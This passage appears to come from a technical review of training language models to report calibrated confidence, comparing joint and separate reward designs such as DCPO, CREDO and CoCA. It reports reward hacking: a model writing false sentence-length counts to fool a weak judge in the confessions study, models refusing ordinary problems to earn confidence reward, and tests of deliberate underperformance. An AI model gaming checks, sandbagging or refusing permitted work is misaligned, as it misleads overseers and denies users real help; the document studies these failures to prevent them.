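| DCPO | 60.8%, 0.128 | 72.2%, 0.217 | 57.6%, 0.153 |

The joint reward lowered accuracy in all three comparisons, while DCPO kept accuracy close to or above that of correctness-only training. DCPO's apparent gain of 3.4 points in Ma and colleagues' experiment comes mostly from the prompt, since their correctness-only model scored 60.4% when it did not have to state a confidence.

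In the same experiment, training with the joint reward gave lower accuracy than correctness-only training only on the hardest tests, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Joint training scored 32.8% and 24.1% on these, compared with 40.0% and 28.3% for correctness-only training, but it did slightly better on the three easier tests. The weak incentive to improve on hard questions when λ = k would explain this pattern at least as well as a conflict between the two goals. The pattern could also be partly chance, since each AIME set has only 30 problems.

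The two groups disagree about calibration, possibly because DCPO's confidence reward is not proper. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is the average of the output's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group. Suppose 70% of a large group's answers are right and the model cannot tell which ones. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Reporting 0.85 gives an expected difference of 0.15, while honestly reporting 0.70 gives 0.21, so the reward favours overconfidence.

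Squaring the gap would make 0.70 the best report in this example. Fan and colleagues square it in their own method, CREDO, which also measures confidence without sampling a number. The model has two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and its confidence is the relative probability of the "high" token. As in ConfTuner, training adjusts that probability directly. In one run, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy on mathematics with a calibration error of 0.094.

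CREDO still uses the mixed target, which reduces noise but makes the confidence less specific to each answer. Suppose a model gets a question right on 60% of attempts but has good reason to think that one attempt has a 90% chance of being right. With equal weights and groups of eight, the best report for that attempt is about 77%. Using only the attempt's own result as the target would remove this bias but make the signal noisier.

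### Confessions

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers reward a model separately for reporting on its own conduct. After the model answers, they ask it to write a "confession" listing the instructions a good answer should have followed, whether the answer followed each one, and any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the model's reward for the original task.

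The researchers tested this with a deliberately weak judge, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number, such as "(12)", after a sentence even when the count was wrong. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the answers, yet the confessions became nearly 100% accurate.

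Barak and colleagues think this happened because honesty was the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Admitting a wrong count is easier than writing sentences of exactly the right length, and the judge can easily check a specific fault once the model identifies it. The argument is weaker for faults the model does not admit, because checking a claim that nothing went wrong can be as hard as checking the original answer.

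In later tests on unfamiliar tasks, training generally made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour and say it had broken an instruction. Results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, but most of those cases were borderline. In them, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to avoid a high score. Models also confessed less reliably when they had misunderstood the task than when they had broken the rules on purpose.

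Keeping the rewards separate matters for confessions for the same reason as for confidence. Barak and colleagues expect blatant misconduct to be the easiest to confess convincingly, so a confession reward that also trained the original answer could encourage blatant misconduct, much as a confidence score can encourage answering "Unknown". But confession training relies on a judge's opinion of a written report, so it lacks the mathematical guarantee of a proper score. Good results with confessions are therefore only indirect evidence about numerical confidence.

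### Where the two parts still interact

When one model produces both the answer and the confidence, it uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for both, so training the confidence can accidentally change the answers. Unlike an unsafe joint reward, this interference does not systematically favor wrong answers. Accuracy stayed stable in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the interference can be small. Continuing to reward correct answers also helps reverse any loss of accuracy.

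Stating the confidence first makes the two rewards harder to separate, but it lets a system pass a difficult question to a stronger model before spending time on an answer. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of ConfTuner, used a method called CoCA to train models to state their confidence first. The confidence appears after about 10 tokens, compared with about 840 on mathematics for a model that answers first.

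In a joint reward with k above λ, stating low confidence can give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. CoCA prevents this by training the answer only on correctness, but the confidence tokens can still affect the answer that follows. Suppose the model tends to refuse after writing a confidence of 0. If the confidence reward depended only on whether that one answer was correct, writing 0 would get a perfect score and become more likely.

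CoCA reduces the incentive to hedge by comparing the model's stated confidence with the share of right answers in the whole group. In a group of 16, one refusal lowers that share by at most 1/16. The correctness reward also still trains the model to answer properly after it states low confidence.

Li and colleagues compared separate and joint rewards for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on mathematics.

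| Test | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, joint | Calibration error, separate | Calibration error, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.9% | 52.8% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Code | 77.5% | 77.4% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Factual questions | 29.0% | 29.2% | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Separating the rewards did not improve accuracy, although it did in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Most of the accuracy gap on mathematics comes from the 2025 AIME, where the model with separate rewards solved one of 30 problems and the model with the joint reward solved four. The model with separate rewards was worse calibrated on mathematics but better calibrated on the two unfamiliar subjects, especially code.

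Li and colleagues first trained a model for correctness and then used only the confidence reward. In the second stage, its responses became much shorter and it began to refuse ordinary problems. For example, when asked to find a missing coordinate that would make two vectors parallel, it output a confidence of 0.003 and a request for more context. Their description doesn't make clear whether the confidence reward also trained the answer tokens in this stage. If it did, the refusals are ordinary confidence reward hacking; otherwise, changes to the early confidence tokens or the shared weights were enough to spoil the answers.

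Separate rewards are harder to apply when a model works out its answer and its confidence in a single chain of thought, because the developer must decide which reward trains that reasoning. If only the correctness reward does, the model has no direct incentive to reason in ways that make its confidence more accurate. If both do, reasoning that leads to "Unknown" with confidence 0 can again earn more than reasoning that leads to an honest attempt. Training the reasoning on both rewards therefore still requires k to be no larger than λ.

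Fan and colleagues avoid most of this by having the model write its answer, then an analysis of how sure it is, and then its confidence. The confidence reward trains the analysis, which comes too late to change the answer.

### The case for joint training

Damani and colleagues suggest that a single model can judge its answers better because it can reuse the reasoning that produced them. Learning to spot errors might also help the model avoid them. Fan and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they removed the written analysis from CREDO, accuracy on mathematics fell from 75.3% to 70.9%, although calibration hardly changed. Accuracy also fell when they kept the analysis but stopped rewarding it. Each result comes from a single training run.

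These benefits come from having one model learn both tasks. They do not require a joint reward, because CREDO already uses separate ones. CREDO also uses the confidence to weight how much each answer counts in training. Correct answers given with low confidence and wrong answers given with high confidence count for more than answers whose confidence matched the result. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy on both mathematics and code. The weights are always positive, so they never turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a reward.

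One advantage of a joint reward over separate rewards is that it gives the model a reason to investigate before answering, even if the investigation only reveals whether its answer is right. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and λ and k are both 1, finding out whether it is right raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.5. With separate rewards, reasoning before the answer earns no extra reward unless it improves the answer. An analysis written after the answer can still improve the confidence score by finding a mistake, but the model can't correct the answer unless the developer allows a second attempt.

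### Comparing the designs

The table compares how well the designs prevent hedging and deliberate wrong answers.

| Design | Prevents hedging? | Prevents deliberate wrong answers? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe joint reward | No | Yes, if answers are simply right or wrong | Weaker incentive to improve on hard questions |
| Payment on one task | Mostly, but not with ambiguity aversion | No, if k is too large | About three and a half times as many samples in the earlier example |
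| Separate rewards in one model | Yes, if the answer comes first | Yes, if the answer comes first and the two parts share no reasoning | More complicated training, and possible interference through shared weights |
| Second model as judge | Yes | Yes, if its score never trains the answering model | A second model to train and run, with weaker results on unfamiliar subjects |

For a model that maximises average reward, rewarding only one task, chosen at random, adds noise and prevents neither distortion, so the developer has to choose between a safe joint reward and separate rewards. Separate rewards are better when the model has to keep improving on hard questions, provided that the confidence reward is itself proper. If the training software accepts only one reward per output, or the model has to reason about the answer and its confidence together, the developer needs a safe joint reward,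 preferably with λ larger than k.
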